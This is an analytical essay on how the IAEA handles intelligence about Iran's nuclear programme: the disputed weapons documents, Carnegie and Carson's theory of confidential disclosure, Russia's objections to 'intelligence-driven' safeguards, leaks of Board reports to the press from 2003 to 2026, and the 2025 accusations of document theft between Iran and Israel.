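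Iran had asked for the original documents, or at least copies. *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the IAEA Board* explained that the IAEA had received much of the information only in electronic form and "was unfortunately not authorized to provide copies to Iran". The governments that supplied the documents had kept control of them, and in another statement to the Board, ElBaradei publicly asked those governments to let the IAEA share them. Jenkins, writing after 2014, said Iran had never seen the material in full.

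The suppliers had good reason to refuse Iran full copies. Iranian security officers could have used one to work out which office had produced a file, when it was copied and who had access that week. That could have got the source killed if they were still in Iran. A forger, if there was one, would have had an equally strong reason to keep the files from Iran, which could check them against its own letterheads and staff lists. Originator control protects a source and a forger alike, so an IAEA governor could not tell from the refusal which one it was protecting.

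The restriction mostly limited Iran's ability to challenge the documents themselves. Without copies, Iran could not have its own experts examine the files or show the Board line by line where a date or job title was wrong. Its complaints about style and format were partly to be expected from a state that had seen only extracts. But it did not need copies to explain its own explosives research or to let inspectors talk to the scientists the documents named. ElBaradei asked Iran to say which information was correct, which was fabricated and which had a non-nuclear purpose. Iran could have answered much of that from its own records, though it would have had to guess at whatever it had not seen.

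In 2008 Common Dreams reported that the IAEA had obtained evidence suggesting the documents might be fabricated. Jenkins cites the journalist Gareth Porter, who wrote that a former German official had traced the documents to a member of the Mujahideen-e Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group. Jenkins concludes that there was no proof of fabrication but that it was reasonable to lack confidence in some of the material.

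The IAEA's later findings rested on more than those files. In November 2011 it set out its evidence for the Board under 12 headings. Iran supplied some answers in 2015, as the nuclear deal that year required, and admitted to some work on explosives, which it said was for conventional weapons. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the IAEA concluded in December 2015 that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. It found no credible indications of such work after 2009. It also judged some of its evidence on neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb, weaker than it had first thought. Iran rejected some of the findings, and the Board unanimously closed the file.

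The next round of intelligence was easier to check. In 2018 Israel stole an archive of documents on Iran's past nuclear programme and shared it with the IAEA. Inspectors visited three undeclared sites in 2019 and 2020 and found traces of processed uranium at each. Iran could still dispute what the archive showed, but it also had to explain uranium that the IAEA's own staff had collected. By early 2025 the IAEA still had no credible explanation for the particles at two of the sites.

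### Does secrecy bring in more intelligence?

Governments often keep quiet about violations they would like to expose. The political scientists Carnegie and Carson call this a disclosure dilemma in *Secrets in Global Governance*. Revealing a violation has "incrimination benefits", such as penalties for a rival, but also "adaptation costs", when others use the revelation to change their behaviour in ways that harm the disclosing state. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia, Germany released drone photographs that helped to reveal mass graves, and the perpetrators returned to destroy the graves and scatter the evidence. The dilemma arises only when both are present, because a state would publish if there were only benefits and would have no reason to if there were only costs.

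An earlier draft of Carnegie and Carson's theory describes a case from 1978, when the United States had clear signs that Pakistan had misled it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicising the information would help other countries act, but they kept it secret. The draft also cites a 1963 CIA damage assessment, which found that publishing intelligence during the Cuban missile crisis had impaired American intelligence collection.

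Removing the sensitive details is a poor solution, because governments have reasons to lie about their rivals and few people believe a claim without evidence. The degraded photographs that reach the IAEA have the same problem. Carnegie and Carson favour an organisation that can receive the full evidence, check it in private and announce only its conclusion. They found that almost half of international organisations have some kind of confidentiality process.

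In *Nuclear Proliferation*, a chapter of their book, Carnegie and Carson (2020) combined new data on intelligence disclosures to the IAEA with an analysis of every known case of nuclear proliferation. They report that stronger protection for intelligence at the IAEA led states to share more of it and reduced the number of suspected nuclear facilities. According to *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, the central reform was the IAEA's shift after Iraq from checking states' own reports to accepting intelligence about them.

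The finding on sharing is plausible, and Baute's account of the large amount of material that governments sent his Iraq team in the later 1990s supports it. The size of the effect is harder to estimate, because several changes between 1991 and 1997 could each have made governments more willing to share. The Cold War ended, Iraq's programme came to light, the IAEA began to analyse open sources, and the Board approved both the confidentiality regime and the Additional Protocol.

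The finding on suspected facilities is weaker evidence. A facility becomes "suspected" partly because someone has intelligence about it, so the outcome depends on the variable used to explain it. The number of countries that have tried to build a bomb is also small, so decisions by a few governments can change the pattern.

The cases above fit the theory only loosely. Washington let the Board see its photographs of North Korea four years before the 1997 regime took effect, yet it withheld its intelligence on Syria for months, more than ten years after. Secrecy makes sharing less risky, but a government that is considering an air strike or fears a war may have other reasons to withhold intelligence.

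Carnegie and Carson also warn that an organisation that depends on volunteered secrets cannot control which ones it gets, so the best-informed states can "turn the spigot" on and off and influence who comes under scrutiny. The United States shares more intelligence with the IAEA than any other country. According to the review, this has brought more scrutiny for Iran and less for American allies such as Pakistan.

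That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Pakistan never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA safeguards only particular facilities and materials there. Unlike in Iran, the agency has no general mandate to look for undeclared activities. A fairer test would compare two states with the same kind of agreement, one friendly to the United States and one hostile to it. The underlying concern is still sound, because nobody outside the supplying government can know how much intelligence it withheld.

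In *International Verification and Intelligence*, James Acton, a physicist and arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, accepts that sharing intelligence is risky for both intelligence agencies and international inspectors, but considers it critical to verifying arms control agreements (Acton, 2014). Intelligence agencies are flexible and good at finding the first signs of a hidden site, while inspectors have the legitimacy to go there and confirm or disprove the suspicion. Because neither can easily do the other's job, Acton wants steps to make sharing more common and less controversial.

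North Korea in 1993 is a good example of the division of labour he describes, and Syria shows what happens without it. The Iranian documents are a harder case for his argument. The IAEA could check a suspicious place by visiting it, but many of the files described past calculations and plans, and there was often no site where soil samples could settle the matter.

### The quarrel over "intelligence-driven" safeguards

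By 2012 the IAEA wanted to extend its "state-level" approach, under which it plans inspections country by country, to more states. It had described its methods as "information-driven" because this planning drew on many sources. Russian diplomats called them "intelligence-driven", and at a closed Board meeting that June Russia objected that the approach was discriminatory.

This was a sharp reversal, because Russia had supported changes to safeguards since 1995. Hibbs offers several explanations. In November 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, had given the Board intelligence-based details about Iran, which soon became public, and Russia thought this had damaged diplomacy. American intelligence had also embarrassed Russia by revealing in 2009 a secret Iranian enrichment plant at Fordo that Russia had not known about, and by implicating a former Soviet weapons scientist in helping Iran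 to build equipment for explosive tests. Russian officials worried that the next allegations might concern a neighbour such as Belarus.

Iran's ambassador, Ali Asghar Soltanieh, told the Board in 2012 that Western countries wanted to use intelligence to "enter the national security domain of member states", mainly developing ones. He claimed to speak for more than a hundred non-aligned countries. Hibbs doubted this and estimated that perhaps a dozen states were refusing to endorse the plans. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, the Philippines, South Africa and Switzerland mostly wanted to know how the system would work.

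Some ideas circulating at the time justified their caution. At a treaty meeting in April 2012, one European country suggested that the IAEA consider whether a state was a democracy. The proposal failed, but Russia asked for a list of the factors the IAEA meant to use.

The IAEA sent the Board a report in August 2013. Governors took note of it in September but asked so many questions that the Secretariat held six technical meetings with member states between January and July 2014. It answered the questions in the supplementary document in August 2014.

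| Worry | Reply in 2014 | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The IAEA will treat states unequally | The same procedures apply to all states with the same type of agreement | The plan for each state stays internal, so governments cannot compare them |
| Political opinions will affect the plans | Staff use a closed list of six factors and make no judgement about a state's intentions | One factor, a state's cooperation, still requires some judgement |
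| States without an Additional Protocol will face its demands anyway | The approach creates no new rights or obligations | Little, if inspectors keep to it |
| False intelligence will start a case | Staff review all information and approach the state before going further | Neither the state nor the Board has a right to learn where it came from |

The six factors answer the second worry fairly well. They are:

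- the type of safeguards agreement and the IAEA's latest conclusion about the state;
- its nuclear facilities and technical abilities;
- the competence of its national accounting system;
- whether the IAEA can use particular measures there, such as remote monitoring;
- its cooperation with the IAEA;
- the IAEA's practical experience in the country.

The document defines cooperation by facts such as prompt reports, access for inspectors and visas, and its list does not include democracy. This leaves less room for political opinion than the word "cooperation" suggests.

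In October 2014, two months after the IAEA's reply, Russia's governor, Grigory Berdennikov, told a safeguards symposium that member states were still expected to trust the Secretariat's choice of information. He argued that if the Secretariat used information other than its own inspection data, it should "duly disclose its origin" and defend the information's credibility in open discussion at the Board.

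Berdennikov's proposal that the IAEA name its sources would have helped accused states a great deal. An accused state could have pointed out that the source was an enemy, an exile group or a government with a record of false claims, and governors could have judged the evidence accordingly. But the rule would also have given 35 delegations, some of them friendly to the accused, a clue to who had betrayed its secrets. If Carnegie and Carson are right about why states share intelligence, suppliers would have responded by sending less, and inspectors would have lost the tips that lead them to undeclared sites. The IAEA had little reason to refuse the proposal for commercial satellite pictures and journal articles, which it would also have covered, because naming those sources harms nobody.

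Russia had also argued in 2012 that the Board should approve future changes to safeguards, while IAEA officials maintained that the Secretariat alone had the legal authority to decide how to carry them out. Governors were asked only to "take note" of the 2014 document. They did so that September, and the Secretariat went on drawing up its plans for individual states.

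## Which confidential material about Iran reached the press, and by what route?

For more than twenty years, news agencies have obtained the IAEA's confidential reports on Iran before the Board meets to discuss them. Reporters have also published papers that the Secretariat never meant the Board to see. In most of the best-documented cases, the leaker is still unknown.

| Date | What came out | Who released it | How sure |
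|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | First results of uranium samples from Natanz | Unknown | Iran blamed no one by name |
| June 2005 | A senior official's statement on plutonium research | Unknown | Some sign of a Secretariat source |
| September 2009 | Internal assessment of possible weapons work | Unknown; perhaps staff, then a government | One outlet's claim |
| November 2012 | Graph of a nuclear explosion's yield | Officials of a country critical of Iran | High, though the country is unknown |
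| August 2015 | Draft arrangement on the Parchin military site | Unknown | Several parties had access |
| December 2020 | Report on new centrifuges at Natanz | Probably someone in a delegation | Moderate, from the timing |
| June and November 2026 | Reports on inspectors' lack of access | Probably someone in a delegation | Moderate, from the timing |

### Samples and plutonium, 2003 and 2005

Iran set out its early complaints about leaks in a defence of its nuclear programme, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 12 September 2005 from the Permanent Mission* (2005). In 2003, IAEA inspectors took samples at a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz and found particles of highly enriched uranium, which the plant could not have made. Iran then told the IAEA in confidence that foreign middlemen had sold it used, contaminated centrifuge parts. Iran complained that the sample results reached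 the media immediately, before the laboratory work was finished, and that "a certain country" used them to try to take the dispute away from the IAEA.

Two years later the Director General reported that the analysis tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the particles. The leak did Iran some harm, because newspaper readers learned of the uranium long before they could learn that it had probably arrived on imported parts. Iran's secrecy about the purchases also added to the suspicion.

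Iran said that in June 2005 Western media received a highly confidential statement on its plutonium research before the head of safeguards had presented it to the Board. This was apparently the IAEA's *Statement of the DDG-SG In the June 2005 Board of Governors' Meeting* (2005), which is marked "highly confidential" and is now online. Iran complained that selective reporting had confused almost all the governors about the research, which the IAEA estimated had separated about 200 milligrams of plutonium. Few people would normally have the text of a speech before its delivery, so this leak suggests a source in the Secretariat more strongly than most leaks do, unless delegations had received advance copies.

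### The internal assessment, 2009

The 2009 leak came during a public dispute about whether the IAEA was hiding evidence. France and Israel alleged that the agency had left important information out of its latest report, according to DW's *UN agency under fire* (2009). ElBaradei, then Director General, called the allegations politically motivated and complained that member states had "fed" them to the media, according to CCTV's *IAEA refutes accusations of withholding inf. on Iran's nuclear activities* (2009).

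The IAEA (2009) then explained that it had described to the Board all third-party information that its staff had vetted and corroborated and that the supplier had agreed to let Iran see. Both sides could therefore have been telling the truth, since the IAEA did not pass on information that failed either condition.

On 17 September the Associated Press quoted a confidential paper titled "Possible Military Dimension of Iran's Nuclear Program". Jahn, the AP's Vienna correspondent, reported that the IAEA's experts believed Iran could make a bomb and had worked on a missile system to carry it. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, published longer extracts on 2 October in *Excerpts from Internal IAEA Document on Alleged Iranian Nuclear Weaponization* (2009). It described a 67-page working document that the IAEA's experts had revised at least once, and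 warned that the document's use of "the Agency" did not mean the IAEA had approved its contents.

The leak made an unfinished judgement look official. The draft stated that Iran had enough information to design and build a workable device, but also that Iran could not yet fit a nuclear payload to its Shahab 3 missile with any confidence that it would work. The IAEA's *Recent Media Report on Iran* (2009) repeated that the agency had no concrete proof of a weapons programme, past or present. The agency's final assessment in 2015 was more definite about Iran's earlier work.

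Governors also learned from the press what IAEA staff thought, after the Director General had chosen not to tell them. *The National*, citing *The Times*, reported that ElBaradei and his staff were fighting over whether to publish the staff's paper, and that foreign governments were pushing for its release to increase pressure on Iran. Those governments and some of the staff had a motive to leak it.

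IPS, a news agency, reported that Heinonen gave the draft to Western governments that summer and that someone leaked it to the press in September, but it did not say who leaked it. The Associated Press and the institute did not name their sources. Even if Heinonen did share the draft, he might not have breached confidence, because the institute thought that the IAEA's experts might have consulted weapons specialists in member states. Sharing a draft for technical advice can be part of the job, though giving it to a reporter is not.

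The Institute for Science and International Security also reported that the wife of an Iranian recruited by German intelligence had smuggled the underlying files out of Iran, and that officials assumed her husband was dead. The institute attributed this to intelligence officials, so the most dangerous detail in the article did not come from the IAEA's files.

### The yield graph, 2012

The leak of November 2012 has the clearest source. According to an Associated Press story carried by CBS News, officials of a country critical of Iran gave the AP a graph on condition that it name neither them nor their country. The graph had a caption in Farsi and showed the energy of a simulated nuclear explosion peaking at just over 50 kilotons, more than three times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A senior diplomat whom the AP considered neutral confirmed, without authorisation, that the IAEA had the graph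 and had referred to it in its 2011 report.

According to Hibbs, many people in Vienna suspected that the leak came from disgruntled Israeli or Western officials who wanted to prevent negotiations with Iran. The leaker may not have broken any confidentiality rule. Two member states had given the IAEA such diagrams, and if one of them also gave the graph to the press, it was releasing its own material. Originator control allows a supplier to do that even while the IAEA has no permission to give Iran a copy.

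The story hurt Iran, but it also damaged confidence in the evidence against the country. Albright, the head of the institute that had published the 2009 extracts, thought the graph looked genuine but the yield it showed was too big for a practical design. He suggested that whoever produced it was trying to understand the process. Arms Control Wonk's *Iran, Immunity and Diagrams* (2012) left open whether the graph was authentic, but described the evidence of a covert Iranian programme up to 2003 as very strong. Thielmann argued in *Is AP's "Iranian Graph" Explosive News?*, written for the Arms Control Association, that the leakers' stated motive should have made the news agency more cautious.

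The leak may also have endangered individuals. An intelligence summary that came with the graph named three Iranian scientists, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Majid Shahriari and Fereidoun Abbasi. Shahriari had been assassinated in 2010, and Abbasi had survived an attempt the same day. Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020, but the UN Security Council had publicly sanctioned him in 2007, so the leak did not reveal who he was.

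### The Parchin draft, 2015

In August 2015 the Associated Press published the text of a draft arrangement between Iran and the IAEA for Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected past explosive tests. Under the draft, Iranian staff would take the environmental samples. The US Congress was then debating the nuclear deal, and opponents used the draft as evidence that Iran would inspect itself. Amano, the IAEA's Director General, said that this misrepresented the arrangement, but that he was legally obliged not to publish the final text.

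This leak is hard to attribute because the news agency's source was anonymous. Iran and the Secretariat both had the text, and the IAEA had briefed American officials on it. Opponents of the deal had the most obvious motive, but that does not show who supplied the document.

### From the Secretariat to the newsroom

Most leaks are more routine. The Secretariat posts the Director General's reports on GovAtom, where every member state can read them. In the 2021 letter that the IAEA circulated, Iran said that more than 1,000 people from all the member states had access, including some who had left their diplomatic missions but still had active accounts. The IAEA had more than 170 members at the time, so that is about six people per state. Reports on the 2015 deal also went to the UN Security Council, and Iran complained that the Council published them before the Board had decided to make them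 public.

On 2 December 2020 Iran wrote to the IAEA that it intended to install three more groups of advanced IR-2m centrifuges at Natanz. The Director General reported this to member states, and by 4 December Reuters had the report. According to *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked* (2020), by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, Iran's ambassador, Gharib Abadi, objected that the report had appeared in the media before the governors could even find it. He wanted the IAEA to reconsider its use of GovAtom. Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's envoy, also criticised the leak and liked the idea of stronger protection, but asked whether it would help.

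The same thing happened twice in 2026. In June the French news agency AFP saw a report describing the lack of access to Iranian sites as a "proliferation concern". Gharib Abadi, by then deputy foreign minister, called the report a tool of political pressure, according to Dawn's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog* (2026).

The IAEA circulated its next report on Friday 13 November, and the Associated Press had seen it by early afternoon in Vienna. The AP story, published by Naharnet as *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, quoted Iran's message to the IAEA that talks on resuming inspections could not proceed under American threats of attack. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) was about a plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but had not let inspectors visit. The Board was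 due to meet the following week.

Two days later Esmaeil Baghaei, the Iranian foreign ministry's spokesman, blamed American and European pressure for repeated early leaks to Western media and called the leaks a structural and intentional flaw in the IAEA's management, according to *US & European Influence Destroys IAEA's Credibility* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He offered no evidence that the IAEA's managers intended the leaks. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026), on the same press conference, covered his complaint about one-sided reports but not the one about leaks.

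These leaks harm Iran mainly by making it answer press accounts before the Board has discussed the evidence. Iran also fears for its security, and in 2005 it asked the IAEA to consider the threat of armed attack by Israel when preparing reports. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The quarterly reports are an unlikely source of targets, though, because the locations of the main plants had been public for years. The information about inspectors' lack of access is even less harmful, because Iran openly defends its refusal to admit them.

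### Members or staff?

The evidence mostly points to member states as the source, but it is largely circumstantial. Secretariat staff write the quarterly reports, so they have them before anyone else. If staff were the usual source, some stories should appear before the Secretariat circulates the report. In 2020 and November 2026 the stories came just afterwards, when hundreds of diplomats had also received it. A careful member of staff could wait until then to leak a report, so the timing makes member states the more likely source but doesn't prove it.

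Delegations also leak their own papers, which the Secretariat did not write. In June 2026 the United States was showing other governments on the Board a draft resolution on Iran, and Reuters saw the text before the meeting. The Reuters story appears in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*, beneath the older article on Iran's complaint.

Staff are more plausible sources for the 2005 statement and the first step of the 2009 leak. Iran's public complaints don't distinguish between the two groups. In 2005 it said that the Director General's reports "have always been released *to*" Western media before Board meetings, which implies that somebody handed them over. Its 2021 quotation of the sentence has "by" instead of "to", which removes that implication.

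### Iran's 13 proposals

In 2005 Iran asked that every effort be made to protect its information. By 2021 it had 13 proposals, some of which would address the points where leaks probably occur. Others would protect Iran from the Board's scrutiny as well as from the press. The proposals are numbered below in the order they appear in the letter.

| Proposal | Route it addresses | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
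| Rethink GovAtom as the only channel (7) | Reports passing through more than 1,000 accounts | Useful, especially if the IAEA closes old accounts |
| Send reports only to Board members (8) | The same accounts | Far fewer readers, but the main suspects keep access |
| Secure the copies sent to the Security Council (9) | Early release in New York | Useful, at little cost to the Board |
| Remind members of their duty and investigate breaches (6) | Leaks by delegations | Well aimed, but hard to enforce |
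| Set up a complaints procedure covering current and former staff (10) | Leaks by staff | Useful, including its check on former officials' GovAtom access |
| Consider a confidentiality commission (12) | Any breach | Could settle disputes, but might never find the leaker |
| Mark every report on Iran "confidential" (4) | None directly | A stricter label on a paper that still leaks |
| Leave detail out of reports and briefings (3) | Any leak | Leaks do less harm, and governors learn less |
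| Publish only with Iran's consent (5) | Official release only | The inspected state gains a veto |
| Hold meetings with Iran, brief it and let it visit, brief members, and report yearly (1, 2, 11, 13) | None directly | More accountability, though a visit could expose the IAEA's own defences |

Proposal 8 would cut the number of accounts to about 200, if Board members had no more accounts than average. But the United States, Britain, France and Russia are designated to Board seats almost permanently. The governments that Iran accuses of leaking would therefore still receive every report, while most importing states would lose access until their next elected term.

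The easiest improvement would be to close the accounts of diplomats who have left, which needs no vote on what information the Board may see. Logging who opens each report would also help, but less so on the day of release, when many delegations would open it within the same few hours. An invisible mark on each copy could identify a leaker who hands over the file, but not a diplomat who lets a reporter read the screen, and news agencies usually say only that they have "seen" a report.

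Requiring Iran's consent for publication would not stop governors from reading the reports. It would keep the reports from outside analysts, whom small delegations may rely on to interpret the figures, and from other members if the Secretariat also stopped sending them copies. It would not stop leaks either. Reporters would still see the text, but the public would have only the parts they quoted and no official version to check them against.

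### How much detail does the Board need?

The proposal to remove detail is the most serious of the 13. It would work, because a vague report is hardly worth leaking. The years after 2016 offer a good test of whether the Board could still do its job with less detail.

After the nuclear deal took effect in January 2016, the IAEA began to report on whether Iran was keeping to the deal's limits. Critics in Washington, including Heinonen, complained that the new reports left out figures that earlier ones had contained. The IAEA replied that its mandate had changed. In 2021 Iran complained that the reports gave too much detail, including nuclear material in "gram quantities" and how its plants were built and run. It cited a technical annex of its safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA may publish a list of facilities and the amounts and types of material in "effective kilograms".

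That annex governs publication, whereas a report to the Board has a different purpose. The unit would also serve governors badly. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, an effective kilogram is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, written as a fraction. The deal limited Iran to 202.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67%:

202.8 × 0.0367² ≈ 0.273 effective kilograms

On 1 July 2019 inspectors found that Iran had 205.0 kilograms of enriched uranium, above the limit of 202.8 kilograms. Even if all of it was at the maximum permitted enrichment, that comes to about 0.276 effective kilograms, compared with 0.273 for the limit. Both figures round to 0.3, so a governor could easily have missed the moment when Iran exceeded the limit.

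Other breaches were just as small. In November 2016 the IAEA reported that Iran had 130.1 tonnes of heavy water, a material used in some reactors, against a limit of 130 tonnes. The type of centrifuge named in the 2020 report mattered because the deal allowed only the older IR-1 machines in the underground plant at Natanz. The Board would have learned almost nothing from a report that Iran was "installing centrifuges". On 10 February 2021, a day after the IAEA issued Iran's letter, the agency told members that inspectors had verified 3.6 grams of uranium metal at Isfahan. The deal banned producing any uranium metal for 15 years, so even those few grams were evidence of a breach.

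Iran has a better case on construction and operating details. Governors rarely need a floor plan, a supplier's name or a maintenance schedule to decide whether a state has exceeded a limit, and these details could help a competitor or a saboteur. A workable rule would give the Board any figure or equipment type it must compare with a commitment, as precisely as the comparison requires, and leave the rest in the Secretariat's files. Governors would still have to trust the Secretariat's judgment of what was relevant, and some would want more detail whenever they suspected a commitment was too narrow.

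Iran itself used a similar method in 2005. It showed inspectors engineering drawings of a uranium plant at Gachin on which a private company had blacked out the names of the people and subcontractors involved. According to Iran, the inspectors found no sign in the remaining content that the drawings were false.

In the same 2005 document, Iran also wanted the Board to receive more information on some matters. It complained that the reports gave it too little credit for letting inspectors into three military sites, Kolahdouz, Lavisan and Parchin, and when inspections failed to support allegations. A report without detail would omit those findings too.

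## Did Israel or Iran obtain secret IAEA documents?

Iran very probably obtained confidential IAEA papers. The accusation that the IAEA passed Iran's secrets to Israel rests mostly on anonymous Iranian sources and on published documents that do not support it. Israel gave the IAEA a large amount of material about Iran, and Iranian officials often treat this as a sign that the IAEA also passed secrets to Israel.

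### The papers in the Tehran archive

Israel stole an archive of more than 100,000 documents and files in January 2018, and the Wall Street Journal saw some of them four years later. *Iran Used Secret U.N. Records To Evade Nuclear Probes* (Norman and Rasmussen, 2022) reported that Iranian military and nuclear officials had obtained confidential IAEA reports between 2004 and 2006. The officials wrote notes on the reports and discussed how to respond to the investigation, including by falsifying company records and cleaning up sites before inspectors arrived. They said they had obtained the reports through "intelligence methods."

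Albright, the former inspector who heads the Institute for Science and International Security, said such papers could let Iran admit what the IAEA already knew, volunteer what it was likely to discover, and better hide the rest, according to the news digest Daily Alert. Iraqi officials tried this in 1991 but had to guess what the inspectors knew.

Naftali Bennett, then Israel's prime minister, said Iran had stolen IAEA documents and used them "to systematically evade nuclear probes", according to AFP's *Israel accuses Iran of stealing documents from UN nuclear watchdog* (2022). *Israel Claims Iran Used IAEA Documents to Cover Up Activity*, on the sceptical website Antiwar.com, accepted that the documents would have given Iran an advantage but called their use in a cover-up a supposition.

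If the officials' notes are genuine, they are evidence that Iran used the IAEA documents, because they discuss what to falsify. But the notes came from Israel, which had an interest in the story. It is easier to check whether Iran had the documents than whether it used them, because the IAEA can compare the copies in the archive with its own originals but has no originals of the Persian notes.

### The finding of May 2025

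In November 2024 the Board of Governors asked the Director General for a full account of Iran's cooperation, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In paragraph 60 of the resulting report, dated 31 May 2025, the IAEA said it had "conclusive evidence" that Iran had "actively collected and analysed" highly confidential agency documents, as quoted in Reuters' *Iran Obtaining Confidential Docs Shows Poor Cooperation*. The IAEA warned that this could undermine its work in Iran.

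Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, added that the documents included questions the IAEA intended to ask in upcoming inspections. Those questions would be more useful to Iran than a finished report, because its officials could agree on answers before the inspectors arrived. The three analysts, who wanted the Board to refer Iran to the UN Security Council, also noted that the IAEA had not explained how Iran got the documents.

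On 9 June the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told reporters that the matter "dates to a few years ago" and that the IAEA had established "with all clarity" that Iranian authorities had its documents. "A few years ago" does not closely match papers from 2004 to 2006. He may have meant when the IAEA made the discovery, or a different set of papers.

A reporter then asked whether the documents were Iranian originals that Israel had seized and supplied. Grossi answered, "No. We received documents from member states, and also we have our own assessments". He may have been describing how the IAEA gathers evidence in general, or he may have been describing what Iran took. In the second case, Iran could have read intelligence that other governments had given the IAEA in confidence. That would be the worse loss, because it could expose the people who had supplied the information.

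The papers can explain at most part of Iran's concealment. According to Albright and colleagues, Iran had cleared the Lavisan-Shian site, a former headquarters of its weapons programme, by early 2004, at about the time its officials began to collect the papers. It demolished buildings at Marivan, a site for explosive tests, after the IAEA had asked to visit in 2019, and it knew from that request which site interested the inspectors. The papers would therefore have helped Iran more in drafting its explanations than in choosing what to demolish.

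### Iran's reply

In its *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), Iran's mission in Vienna called the accusation slander, complained that the IAEA had presented no proof, and demanded that the agency withdraw the claim. Slander implies a false claim, but the mission did not plainly state that Iran had never held the papers. It addressed the subject in one of its 41 numbered comments and answered several other allegations in much more detail.

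The complaint about proof is fair, because the IAEA has not published any of the documents or described them precisely. If its evidence came from the archive, keeping it secret protected little, since Israel was publicly known to have the archive and journalists had seen some of the papers. If it came from a source inside Iran, the agency had a good reason for secrecy. Outsiders therefore have to rely on the IAEA's word, supported by a newspaper report that drew on Israeli material.

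Iran's last term on the Board ended in 2003, so it did not receive papers from 2004 to 2006 as a governor. As a member state, it could lawfully read the Director General's reports about itself. But the Secretariat has no reason to send planned inspection questions to governors, so if Iran had those, they most likely came from the Secretariat's files, staff or equipment.

Iran could plausibly have obtained documents through inspectors' equipment. In May 2011 the Associated Press reported that the IAEA was looking into suspicions that Iranian officials had tampered with inspectors' phones and laptops during visits. The suspected tampering came too late to explain how Iran might have obtained papers from 2004 to 2006, and tampering would not necessarily mean that anyone copied a file.

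### What Iran published in June 2025

Iran made its counter-accusation in the same fortnight. On 10 June 2025 the Iranian agency Fars, citing an Iranian intelligence source, claimed that the IAEA had secretly passed Iran's confidential letters to Israeli intelligence. The Russian state agency TASS relayed the claim in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran — intelligence source*. Iran's intelligence ministry said it had found the evidence in a secret archive it had obtained from Israel.

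Iranian media published the first documents on 12 June, the day the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Tasnim, which is affiliated with the Revolutionary Guards, wrote that Grossi had "fully implemented" Israel's orders, according to Iran International's *Iranian media says alleged document trove points to Israel-IAEA collusion* (2025). The documents were much less incriminating than that claim. Many involved Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the IAEA.

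| Published item | What it supports | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Her request for an "immediate meeting" with Grossi, May 2016 | Israel wanted to speak to him | That he gave Israel anything |
| Records of his visits to Israel | He went there, as was already public | What he discussed |
| Letters and emails between the two | They consulted each other | That safeguards secrets changed hands |
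| A planning memo for a university panel | She took part in academic debate | Any connection with IAEA files |

Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025) dates the meeting request to 10 May 2016. Grossi was then Argentina's ambassador in Vienna and became Director General in late 2019. As an ambassador he could have seen reports submitted to the Board, but he did not control the Secretariat's files on Iran.

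The Jerusalem Post examined the documents and found nothing to show that Grossi had breached his duty to weigh evidence neutrally. It considered the consultations routine and noted that he had also visited Tehran. JNS, a news agency that covers Israel and Jewish affairs, saw no concrete evidence of a breach either. Ynet's *Iran publishes 'sensitive' Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion* described the university memo.

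These outlets are Israeli or sympathetic to Israel, and Iran International is a London-based channel critical of the Iranian government, so their agreement counts for less than an independent review would. A better reason for doubt is that Iran chose what to publish, and a copy of an Iranian letter to the IAEA found in Israeli files would have been far more damaging than a request for a meeting. Iran may be holding back such a letter to protect a source, but it has had more than a year to release a redacted version.

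In September 2025 Iran's intelligence ministry released more material, including pictures of Grossi with his family at Disneyland. According to Iran International, the ministry presented the pictures as proof that Israel spied "on everyone", including the head of the IAEA. Ynet's *Iran publishes alleged leak of Israeli nuclear sites, experts and secret files* noted that nobody could independently verify Iran's claims. If the ministry is right, it has weakened its own case against Grossi, because Israel could have stolen Iran's letters from the IAEA without his help. Iran's complaint would then be about poor security in Vienna, which is serious but very different from collusion.

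### Murdered scientists and sabotaged sites

The most serious Iranian claim is that the IAEA gave Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. TASS attributed this to Fars, which relied on the same anonymous intelligence source. The documents Iran published in June do not appear to include a list of names or a message enclosing one.

Israel also had other ways to learn who the scientists were. The UN Security Council, for example, had publicly sanctioned Mohsen Fakhrizadeh long before his assassination. This doesn't rule out a leak from the IAEA, but the killings alone aren't evidence of one.

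In its June 2025 reply, Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna argued that sabotage was the most probable cause of the uranium particles that inspectors found at Varamin and Turquzabad, two of the undeclared sites. It said Iranian officials had shown traces of sabotage to the head of safeguards on 28 May, and it promised more documents about a "sabotage network".

Sabotage could explain a few particles, but it explains less well the movement of containers that the IAEA tracked at Turquzabad on satellite images from 2010 to 2018. Iran replied that Turquzabad was an ordinary industrial storage area where containers came and went. It also objected that the agency had relied on a single poor-quality image to connect the two sites. Iran's first point is reasonable, but it does not explain how uranium got there.

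### Grossi's remarks about the uranium

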